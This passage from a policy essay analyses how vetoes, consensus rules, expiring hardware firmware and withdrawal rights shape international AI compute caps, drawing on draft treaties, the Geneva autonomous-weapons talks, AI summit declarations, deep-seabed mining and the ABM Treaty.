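| 5.3 | Halving every 5 months | 28 times | About 4,100 times | 1.4 years |
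| 6 | Hypothetical, twice MIRI's figure | 36 times | About 7,800 times | 1.3 years |

The true uncertainty is wider than the table suggests. Ho's team measured how well models predict text, which is only a rough guide to what a dangerous model could do. Their data also end before developers began to rely heavily on giving models extra computing power to answer questions, and a cap on training doesn't count that computing power. But some improvements may work well only in very large training runs, in which case developers who stay under the cap would gain less from them.

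Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues note that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Drafters can plan for a steady threefold gain each year, but they would have little warning of another jump that large.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a cap of 10²⁴ would have prohibited it. With a *g* of 3, a developer could train an equally capable model under the same cap about 15 months later. Any limit on unsupervised groups of chips weakens in the same way. MIRI's draft would allow groups of up to 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) outside monitored facilities. After two years at that rate, fewer than two H100s could do the work that took 16 at the start.

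A state that wants looser rules therefore only needs to block amendments. Suppose better algorithms reduce the strictness of the rule in the earlier example by one point a year. After a year, its strictness will have fallen from 4 to 3, the level the leading state wanted.

After that, the leading state no longer gains from blocking. A year later the rule is worth 2, and both states would prefer a value between 2 and 4. If the leading state lets it fall to 0, the other state might hold out for nearly 6. A leading state that thought ahead would block for about a year and then offer to restore the rule to 3.

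The state that wants strict rules has no comparable strategy. It can veto a higher cap, but a cap fixed at 10²⁴ still weakens over time. With a *g* of 3, the parties would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep its effect the same, and the leading state could block every cut.

Drafters could write the cuts into the treaty, so that the leading state would need the other parties' consent to prevent one. The cap might start at 10²⁴ and fall by two-thirds a year, to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, unless the parties agreed to stop the cuts. But if algorithms improved more slowly than the schedule assumed, the treaty would get stricter each year without anyone having decided that it should, which would make a leading state wary of signing it.

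### A council of two

MIRI's November 2025 draft has the same cap of 10²⁴ operations as the treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement from day to day. If one country wants a lower cap and the other refuses, the existing cap stays in force.

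As in the book's treaty, the technical body's director-general can change the cap for thirty days in an emergency. Here, both governments must agree to keep the change after that. It is unclear whether either could use its general veto to end the change sooner.

Ordinary progress at a *g* of 3 would loosen the cap by only about 9% in thirty days, so the director-general's power to cut the cap matters mainly for sudden discoveries. If a researcher published a method as valuable as the transformer, the director-general could lower it to a seventh of its level overnight. A month later, either government could restore the old cap by withholding its approval, even though developers would still have the new method.

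Other parts of the draft have a much stricter default. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations can't start without written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers may use only techniques on an approved list for these runs, and a new technique stays off the list if either government vetoes it.

This gives each government a way to retaliate. If Washington refused to lower the cap, Beijing could stop approving American runs above 10²² operations, and Washington could do the same to Chinese runs. Both countries would then face a practical limit a hundred times lower than the official cap. A government that expected this response would have less reason to block a moderate cut. However, carrying out the threat would also hurt developers in whichever country retaliated first.

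The two governments must also agree on the technical body's budget and its director-general, who serves for four years. Article III provides no fallback if they deadlock on either. A government that wanted looser enforcement could leave the inspectors without funding by refusing a new budget, much as Oregon voters could once leave a school district without funding.

Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research, mainly because a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as research advances. The article covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on methods for training outside monitored facilities. The technical body would divide this research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must ban. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain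 legal.

If a successful ban reduced *g* from 3 to 1.2, for example, a cap would be 1.44 times as loose after two years instead of nine times. If the ban failed completely, then after a little over four years developers could match the first year's largest legal runs using runs below 10²² operations, which need no approval.

It is hard to judge how well a ban would work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and governments could interview many of them and offer protection to whistleblowers. But a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop an entirely different approach to AI, and intelligence agencies could easily miss them. Scher and colleagues accept that some progress would continue, and they propose that the technical body test new models to track it.

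The research ban, which the draft relies on to protect the cap from a veto, would also need updating as researchers tried new approaches. The director-general could extend it for thirty days in an emergency, but either government could then veto making the extension permanent.

Under Article XIV, a change to the main text takes effect when the council reaches consensus. Other parties can recommend amendments but have no vote. Under the book's treaty, by contrast, any party could apparently block an amendment. As long as the United States and China are the only council members, Article XIV requires only their support, although Scher and colleagues write that revisions "require substantial support from the parties". The parties would meet every three years to review the agreement.

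Keeping the number of vetoes at two should make it easier to respond to new developments. Scher and colleagues add that the consensus rule protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax it. It does so when states vote openly on raising the cap, but much less when better algorithms loosen the agreement, because that requires no vote and the consensus rule prevents a response.

A leading state would lose far more by leaving the agreement than by blocking changes to it. Article XV of the draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment or hand them to the council's control. Afterwards it could still face sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. If those threats were credible, a leading state that disliked the agreement would have good reason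 to stay in and use its veto. But the draft's harsh terms for leaving depend on someone being able to make the United States or China give up its chips, which is very doubtful.

### Rules that expire on the chip

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a design in which blocking a rule change can shut down AI chips. Each chip would contain a tamper-resistant processor that monitors the chip and can enforce rules on it. States would change the rules by issuing new firmware, the software built into a device. In the basic version, every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must sign each update.

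Each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and the chips would lock if the approvers hadn't signed a new one by then. Aarne and Petrie chose to have updates expire because owners might otherwise keep running old, looser rules. Expiry also limits the loosening described earlier. With a *g* of 3, a training cap becomes about 32% looser in three months, and then the approvers have to review it.

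Aarne and Petrie argue that if every approver has to agree to a new rule, the one most willing to take risks decides how cautious the whole system is. That follows if the old rules continue when talks fail. If the chips lock instead, the default moves to 10 on the strictness scale. The approver that most wants to keep building AI then needs a deal most, so the most cautious approver, which minds a shutdown least, has the stronger bargaining position.

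Aarne and Petrie worry that approvers would abuse this power. One could refuse to sign until the others made concessions unrelated to safety. The worst case is an approver that has secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips. By refusing to sign, it could disable its rivals' chips while its own kept running.

Their remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the current rules without agreeing on new ones. The number of signatures needed for an extension then decides what the default is. With three approvers, the possibilities are these:

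| Signatures needed to extend | Who can keep the old rules running | Who can make the chips lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any one approver | All three together |
| 2 | Any two approvers | Any two approvers |
| 3 | All three together | Any one approver |

If one signature is enough to keep the old rules in force, a leading state can extend them for as long as it likes and wait for better algorithms to make them less restrictive. If all three signatures are needed, each approver can withhold its own to win concessions from the others. A majority rule lies in between, but two approvers could still join forces against the third. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some people might welcome this pressure, because it could force a reluctant approver to accept safer rules or share the benefits of AI more fairly.

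Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose all three approvers agree on stricter rules, but one of them can extend the old rules alone. It could secretly sign an extension and install it in some of its own data centres, where the chips could not detect that a newer update existed. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder. Chips could also report which version they are running and block a return to an older one, although a government might claim that the missing chips were lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key inside a secure processor that numbers every signature and prevents the key from signing two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of this to later research.

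A gentler default would be a fallback ruleset. When the rules expired, the chips would revert to a short list of permitted uses instead of locking entirely. Small computations would always be legal, and running models that the authorities had already found safe might be too. Hospitals and businesses could keep using their AI systems while governments argued about new training. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights, since no later update could take these uses away.

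A fallback ruleset would make hostage-taking less damaging and might remove the need for extensions. But frontier development would still stop, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to find an indefinite halt unacceptable. They also think the ruleset would be very difficult to build into early hardware, so the first chips might have to either lock or keep running under the old rules.

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto without trying to weaken it. The argument for this is that advanced AI could affect everyone's survival, so its development should require the consent of every major power. This would work best if governments could separate the chips used for research from those that run existing services. An approver could then stop new development without switching off services people already depend on.

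The case against is strong while that separation remains hypothetical. An approver could threaten the whole AI industry over a trade dispute, and the threat would be most useful to a government with little AI industry of its own. A leading state would foresee this before signing and would probably refuse to install such chips unless it could extend the rules alone. That power would bring back the old-rule default and the loosening that comes with it.

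If a vote replaced the approvers, Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would insist on enough votes to block new rules alone, because the others could otherwise write rules that slowed down one country's chips or models. They give the number of votes needed to block as *n* − *k*, but this is one too few. If a rule needs *k* of *n* votes to pass, blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1.

Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, a rule under which later updates can only loosen restrictions. After a serious AI accident, for example, governments might ban all large training runs and then permit particular kinds as they proved safe. A state would know when it joined that the rules could never become stricter, so it would not need a veto against new restrictions. But as Aarne and Petrie point out, the parties could not tighten the limit if better algorithms made runs below it dangerous.

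### A treaty with an end date

A whole treaty can expire too. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) proposes a five-year cap on the computing power used to train AI, and assumes China and NATO members have signed it. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to address AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they may agree to extend the treaty for two years or to terminate it.

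Finke doesn't say what happens if the governments agree on neither the proposed conditions nor an extension. Since he writes that the agreement should end after five years, it would presumably lapse. Each of the 33 governments could then end the cap by rejecting both. To avoid deadlock, Finke suggests the treaty could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough to move to the next phase. That would take the veto away from most parties, but the United States and China would surely insist on being in the group.

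The value of a lapse to a leading state depends on how well it expects to do without a treaty. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of this choice to study whether states would join an AI agreement and keep to it. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, and both losing an AI race and a catastrophe a value of 0. If winning is worth *W*, the risk of catastrophe in a race is *r*, and a state's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe is *s*, the race is worth *W* × (1 − *r*) × *s* to that state.

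The paper's example sets the value of winning at 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe at 10%. If the leading state has an 80% chance of winning, a race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to it, slightly more than the treaty. The race is worth only 0.27 to a rival with a 20% chance. Because only the rival badly needs an extension, the leading state can demand a higher cap in return for its signature.

If the risk of catastrophe were above about 17%, the leading state would also prefer the treaty. Aarne and Petrie base their 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The value they assign to winning is a judgement. With inputs this uncertain, the model can't predict whether Washington would let a treaty lapse, but it shows that the decision could depend on how dangerous American officials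 believe a race to be, and that they would have more bargaining power if they seemed unworried.

A fixed cap would also become looser over five years. Finke assumes a limit on computing power like MIRI's and accepts that it would not stop AI from improving. With a *g* of 3 and no ban on research, the cap would be 243 times as loose by the end of the first term and almost 2,200 times as loose after a two-year extension. By then an extension might restrain developers so little that a leading state would readily agree to it, and the states that wanted strict rules would gain almost nothing from it. They would need a lower cap, but Finke's process is designed to decide when to raise it.

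A known end date would also affect what companies do beforehand. Finke warns that developers who expect the treaty to lapse could use its last years to prepare for a rapid expansion, and that the date would give lobbyists an obvious time to press governments. A company that had built data centres for much larger training runs would have a strong interest in stopping an extension.

Arms control treaties have lapsed in this way before. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term, and the two governments extended it by five years, the maximum allowed. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, allowed any one government to end it for all parties by giving two years' notice. Japan did so in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later.

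Finke also considers conditions that would give a state the opposite power, to keep a cap in place. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift their restrictions once a cautious, internationally monitored AI project exists. Finke notes that if the treaty required a particular country to take part in that project, the country would have considerable influence over whether the restrictions continued. China, for example, could decline to join and so prevent American companies from returning to larger training runs.

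## Blocking by consensus: autonomous weapons talks and AI summits

Many of the bodies in which governments discuss AI decide by consensus rather than by vote, so one formal objection is enough to stop a proposal. The longest-running AI example is in Geneva, where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. These weapons select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. They differ from frontier AI, but the politics are similar because most governments want binding rules and several of the countries that build the technology don't.

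### How a meeting reaches consensus

Consensus requires less than a unanimity clause like the Council of Europe's, because silence counts as agreement and an absent delegation does not block a proposal. To stop one, a delegate has to be in the room and object before the chair declares it adopted.

CND Blog's *Plenary session Friday afternoon* (2026), notes from the UN's drugs commission, records a typical exchange. Russia wanted a document to include a point about the working rules of an expert panel. Colombia replied that the experts were independent and could define their own rules. It then offered to accept the point if the document attributed it to one delegation and added that many others had noted the panel's independence. The chair asked whether delegates agreed to both changes, saw no objection and announced, "It is so decided," without holding a vote.

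A chair who expects an objection usually tries to remove its cause beforehand. In the autonomous weapons talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch kept a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as delegations commented. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes his plan for March 2026, which was to skip the general speeches, take comments on each part of the draft, and then ask delegations to find compromises where they differed.

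If one state says it can't accept a passage, the chair must reword it, remove it or risk losing the whole document on the last day. The prospect of an objection can therefore weaken a draft long before anyone formally objects. Belgium warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to the peace organisation WILPF.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so the default on the strictness scale from 0 to 10 is 0. If 127 states want an 8 and one wants a 1, the strictest text that can pass by consensus is just under 2. If that one state wants no new rules, nothing passes.

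All 128 states have the same right to object, but that right is much less useful to states that want strict rules. Austria could block new rules it considers too weak, but that would leave it with no new rules, which it likes even less. A state that is content with no new rules loses nothing by objecting.

A government can also let a text pass while limiting what it concedes. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the expert talks, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus on the final report, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. Turkey stated for the record that the report created no new legal obligations and that "must" referred only to duties each state already had. It also said the work should not become a step towards a binding treaty. The group adopted the report that night, after In den Bosch "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past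 its deadline.

### Where the consensus rule comes from

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Separate protocols cover particular weapons, and binding rules on autonomous weapons would probably be added as a new protocol.

The treaty text doesn't mention consensus. Under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference open to all states. The conference adopts the protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention by consensus, so an opponent of voting could argue that this wording requires consensus for protocols too, but the wording is ambiguous.

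The consensus requirement comes from the conferences' rules of procedure and from long habit. The parties also wrote it into the expert group's 2023 mandate, quoted in a report by the United Nations (2025), which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature".

By September 2026, supporters of negotiations may have had the numbers to use Article 8. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour, including 70 parties to the convention, more than the 65 needed for a majority of its 128 parties. At a preparatory meeting that month, Panama suggested exploring the article. But a government that wanted the review conference to open negotiations might not have backed a separate conference. Russia could also have attended a separate conference and insisted on consensus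 there.

A protocol under this convention takes effect once twenty states have consented to it. Russia could allow a protocol to be adopted and never join it, but by objecting, it prevents the other parties from adopting one that would apply only to them.

### Twelve years of mandates

The first talks, from 2014 to 2016, were informal. The 2016 review conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties despite its name.

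At the group's meeting in August 2018, a majority of states proposed opening negotiations on a treaty. The United States, Russia, South Korea, Israel and Australia blocked the proposal, according to The Independent's *'Killer robots' ban blocked by US and Russia at UN meeting*. The states instead agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", which Fox Business' *Group US, Russia block consensus at killer robots meeting* describes. One principle was that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons.

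The 2021 review conference achieved even less. Russia and other opponents reportedly stopped the experts from submitting a report on their work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*, and the parties could agree only on ten more days of talks in 2022. Sources told Al Arabiya that India also doubted the need for a treaty (*UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots*, 2021).

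The mandates nevertheless became more specific:

| Year | Task of the expert group |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Explore options and agree on possible recommendations |
| 2021 | Consider proposals and "elaborate, by consensus" possible measures |
| 2023 | Formulate "elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument within two years and recommend its legal nature |

The talks took ten years to move from exploring options to drafting an instrument, and none of these mandates commits the parties to a binding instrument. Opponents could accept each step because it left them free to object to the next.

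### What the experts cut in September 2026

The expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Its final report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that using one lawfully requires control and human judgement. But according to Human Rights Watch, the final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also mentions only international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, whereas the draft covered international law in general.

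Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a more detailed Washington Post account, based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. According to these sources, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day, after the UN cameras had gone off and observers had left. The two delegations reportedly also removed a requirement for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack. Neither government responded to the newspaper's questions.

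Governments were more discreet in public. At the preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted "very important gaps", which it attributed to the need for consensus. Neither country named the states responsible. There is little doubt that the text became weaker, but the evidence about who weakened it comes from campaigners and unnamed sources.

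The automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records what governments wanted from the next mandate:

| State | Position stated in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Austria | Negotiate a protocol; more discussion would settle nothing |
| South Africa | A clear negotiating mandate, but within the convention |
| France | Possibly negotiations, but would accept whatever could win consensus |
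| United States | A multi-year mandate with more sessions each year |
| India | More time for deliberation, without stigmatising new technology |
| China | A "mutually acceptable mandate" |
| Russia | Further discussion; no convincing case for new restrictions |

Russia openly opposed new rules. In this statement, the American delegation said the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applied and when states should review modified weapons, but it did not say it opposed a binding treaty. The United States later proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The request for more time was reasonable on its face, but the proposal shows that the United States wanted a different result as well as a slower timetable.

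### The review conference of November 2026

Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control or accountability. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly vote, and five, including the United States and Russia, had voted against.

When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate, which prevented the parties from adopting an agenda. The conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, moved the dispute into private consultations. Russia's representative nonetheless promised "full, positive and constructive support", The Straits Times reported. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of such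 weapons in Ukraine, but they offered no direct evidence of its motive.

By 20 November, Russia was also demanding changes to the final document, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026). An unnamed diplomat said, without naming the country, that only one delegation was still actively opposing negotiations.

The parties finished just before five the next morning. Thoni said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that "develop" replaced it, while the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, gives the new word as "elaborate". The group has two years to produce an instrument and can recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees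 progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was "still open". But the group must again work by consensus, so in 2028 any party can block the text, the recommendation or both.

Nakamitsu said the procedural fight had kept the conference from reviewing how well states were carrying out the existing convention. Egypt's delegation shouted at the president on the last day over the exclusion of several non-member states, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays a report from The Guardian.

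Diplomats quoted in that report accused Russia of acting in bad faith and said the United States had looked for a statement everyone could accept. That may be fair to both delegations, but it doesn't show what the United States would have done if Russia had given way. One objection is enough to block consensus, so other reluctant governments can appear flexible while someone else takes the blame. The October proposal by the United States suggests it might have accepted talks on a non-binding text and then blocked a binding one.

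China's position is even harder to determine. Antena 3 lists China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, but China had abstained in the General Assembly in October. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told the news agency AFP that China maintained a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Because Russia objected, China never had to reveal whether it would have blocked negotiations itself.

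Russia accepted a new mandate, although it could have blocked one. In September it had called the convention the best possible platform for the issue and said that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive. If the talks had collapsed, treaty supporters would have had a strong reason to start again in a forum where Russia had no veto. That probably limited how much Russia was willing to block.

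The treaty's supporters made little use of the threat to move the talks outside the convention. South Africa, one of the governments calling for negotiations, had warned in September against doing so. Panama came closest to a threat when it questioned the value of repeating the same discussions and proposed cutting them to five days a year. Since Russia wanted the talks to continue in Geneva, a credible threat to leave might have achieved more than another appeal for flexibility.

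### Declarations that nobody can block

Summit declarations work differently. The host circulates a text, governments decide whether to sign it, and a refusal doesn't stop the others. Three recent summits show how little a leading state gives up by refusing:

| Summit | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Signed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military AI) | 35 | Refused | Refused |
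| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed |

In Paris, governments signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the United States did not sign. Britain also refused, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Under a consensus rule, either refusal would have forced France to rewrite the statement or abandon it.

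A year later, the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios told the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI, and evidently saw no conflict between that position and the text. The Paris refusal hadn't kept Washington out of the next summit. It may even have led to a milder text, since a host that wants an American signature has reason to leave out whatever the Americans refused last time. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require the drafting history.

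The A Coruña declaration on military AI called for human accountability for AI weapons, clear chains of command and some openness about oversight. Only 35 of more than 80 participating countries signed, according to Gamereactor's *United States and China refuse to sign international military AI declaration*, which relays a Reuters report. The signatories included France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed the previous summit's text in Seoul in 2024.

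The American refusal accounts for only one of the roughly 25 lost signatures. Some governments may have followed Washington's lead, but the report cites tension between the United States and Europe and a fear of falling behind less constrained rivals. A government with that fear might have stayed away even if the United States had signed. The text stayed the same, but without the two largest military powers it has little bearing on how most of the world's military AI will operate.

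### Does consensus produce rules that states keep?

Several governments defend the Geneva procedure because it keeps the major powers involved. India told the preparatory meeting that the convention was the right forum because it brought those powers together with a wider membership. South Korea said including all major states kept the work practical and effective. The underlying argument is that military powers might follow a rule they had helped to write, while a rule they rejected would restrain only countries without the weapons.

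The convention's older protocols give this argument some support. The parties banned lasers designed to blind people in 1995 and adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. The Guardian overlooked the 2003 protocol when it claimed that the convention had produced no new law in 30 years, a claim Antena 3 repeated. Both protocols were adopted by consensus, and the United States, Russia and China have joined both. But blinding lasers were easier to give up, since no army yet relied on them. Campaigners say that autonomous weapons are already in use in Ukraine and elsewhere, so the military powers would now have to give up much more under a ban.

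The September report is more recent evidence for the defence. The United States said that an agreed description of these weapons had "long eluded us", and Russia accepted the same text. A description that both accept could be useful in a later treaty. But the report creates no duties, so it doesn't show whether states would keep a rule made this way. Agreement was also possible partly because opponents had the more demanding provisions removed.

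Consensus is also a poor way of identifying the states whose cooperation matters. Every party to the convention has a veto, including those with no autonomous weapons. North Korea has no veto because it is not a party, even though it boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system shortly before the conference.

The defence is weaker because a majority cannot impose a protocol on Russia or the United States, since either can decline to join. Refusal would still expose them to criticism, and a widely accepted ban might eventually influence customary law. Turkey evidently worried about this legal effect, because it stated that accepting the September text did not mean recognising its wording as settled custom. A government with that concern has a reason to block a treaty even if it does not intend to join.

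If such a government blocks a protocol, states willing to limit their own weapons would have to negotiate elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions.

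## Blocking without a vote: staying out, withdrawing and threatening others

Moving talks to a new forum removes a reluctant state's right to object, but it doesn't make the state comply. American governments have defeated or reshaped agreements that they couldn't vote down. They refused to join the rules for mining the deep seabed, left the treaty limiting missile defences, and threatened countries that supported a plan to cut shipping emissions.

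### Staying out: the deep seabed

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese lie on the Pacific floor between Hawaii and Mexico, outside any country's jurisdiction. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared such minerals the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds. The Authority would also run its own mining company, called the Enterprise.

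On 29 January 1982 President Reagan listed six objectives for the last round of talks. He wanted participating states' say in decisions to match their stakes and financial contributions. He also wanted amendments to require those states' approval, which for the United States included the Senate's. But under the draft, the parties would hold a review conference fifteen years after commercial mining began. If they couldn't agree on changes within five years, three-quarters of them could adopt amendments. Once three-quarters had ratified, the amendments would bind every party, including those that hadn't approved them.

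The conference adopted the Convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against it, and Reagan announced in July that he would not sign. His objections concerned only the seabed part. In March 1983 he said the United States would follow the Convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation.

The United States also had an alternative to the Convention. In 1980 Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to mine in international waters. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign the Convention, and most other industrial countries signed but did not ratify it. The sixtieth ratification came in November 1993, which meant the Convention would enter into force a year later. Almost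 all of the sixty were developing countries, so the Authority would have few rich members to fund it and little access to mining technology.

The UN Secretary-General had opened informal talks with the holdouts in 1990. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted an agreement that officially "implements" the seabed part of the Convention but overrides much of it:

| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 agreement |
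|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to sell it to the Enterprise if it couldn't buy it elsewhere | The Enterprise buys it on the market or gets it through joint ventures |
| Production | A ceiling protected mines on land | No ceiling |
| The Enterprise's first mine | The parties had to finance it | No duty to finance it |
| Most important Council decisions | Two-thirds or three-quarters of those voting, depending on the subject | Two-thirds, unless a majority of one chamber objects |
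| Review conference | Three-quarters of the parties could bind the rest | Abolished |

The Council, which runs the Authority, has 36 members. If all of them vote, 13 can block a decision that needs two-thirds. The 1994 agreement added chambers, groups of Council members with a shared interest. One chamber consists of four large consumers or importers of the metals, and another of four of the largest investors in seabed mining. Three members of either chamber can block a decision, so the United States would need two partners instead of twelve.

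If it joined, the United States could block the decisions Reagan cared about most without any partners. The Council must adopt mining regulations and amendments to the seabed rules by consensus, so any member can block them. The agreement also reserves a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force on 16 November 1994. That state was the United States, and China cannot take the seat by overtaking the US economy. Staying out had therefore won the United States a formal veto, which it could use as soon as it joined.

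The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. President Clinton sent the convention and a 1994 agreement changing its seabed mining rules to the Senate in October 1994. Republicans won control the next month, and Jesse Helms, the new chair of the Foreign Relations Committee, held no hearings on them. Under later chairs, the committee approved joining by 19 votes to 0 in 2004 and by 17 to 4 in 2007, but the full Senate never voted. In 2012, 34 senators declared their opposition, just enough to deny the treaty the two-thirds majority it needed. They objected to paying royalties to an international body and to its authority over American companies. Joining also seemed less urgent because the US Navy already relied on the convention's navigation rules as customary law.

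The rules changed for other reasons besides American refusal. Other industrial countries also disliked them, metal prices had made early mining unlikely, and many governments had lost faith in state-run companies by 1994. But the agreement addressed Reagan's objections so closely that his refusal must have influenced it. The other governments made a serious mistake by granting the concessions without first securing American ratification. Drafters who want to win over a leading AI state could make a reserved seat or a looser cap take effect only when that state ratifies.

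The United States has recently begun to make serious use of its alternative. In April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up its reviews, and in January 2026 the agency began accepting a single application covering both exploration and mining, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The Metals Company, a Canadian firm with an American subsidiary, has applied to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor, up from about 25,000 in its first application, as it announced in *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Full Compliance* (2026).

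The US government claims it can license deep-sea mining because such mining is a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026). The International Seabed Authority has still not finished its rules for commercial mining, which made a US license more attractive to TMC.

NOAA has not yet granted the mining permit. In May 2026 it certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres, but certification only allows an environmental review to begin. Conservation groups sued in September over NOAA's handling of an exploration application, arguing that the agency had withheld the relevant documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Marine Technology News'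 *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that NOAA expected to decide by mid-December whether to certify the mining application. More than 45 years after Congress passed the act, nobody has shown that a company can mine profitably under it.

### Withdrawing: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each side could then count on its own missiles getting through, which reduced the pressure to build more. The treaty had no end date, and amending it required both governments' consent.

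By the late 1990s the United States wanted a limited defence against a small attack from a country such as North Korea. The Clinton administration proposed changes to the treaty that would allow this. Russia, which had taken on the Soviet role, refused, using its formal veto in the ordinary way to keep the existing rule.

Article XV let a party avoid that veto by withdrawing. The party had to decide for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests", explain those events and give six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001. Finke quotes his public statement that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and hostile states. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and within days work began on silos for interceptor missiles in Alaska.

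A veto over loosening a rule protects the rule only while the other side would rather keep it than leave the treaty. Russia could have accepted a treaty that allowed a small American missile defence and still limited a large one. It refused that change, and the United States withdrew, which left Russia with no treaty.

The right to leave also limits how far other states can tighten a rule. On the earlier scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a shutdown), suppose members of an AI treaty can tighten it by majority vote. The leading state wants a 3 and the majority wants an 8. Leaving would give the leading state a 0, so it will accept any rule up to 6 and leave over anything stricter, just as it would accept up to 6 if the alternative were a lapsed treaty. A majority that wants to keep the leading state in the treaty therefore can't go above 6.

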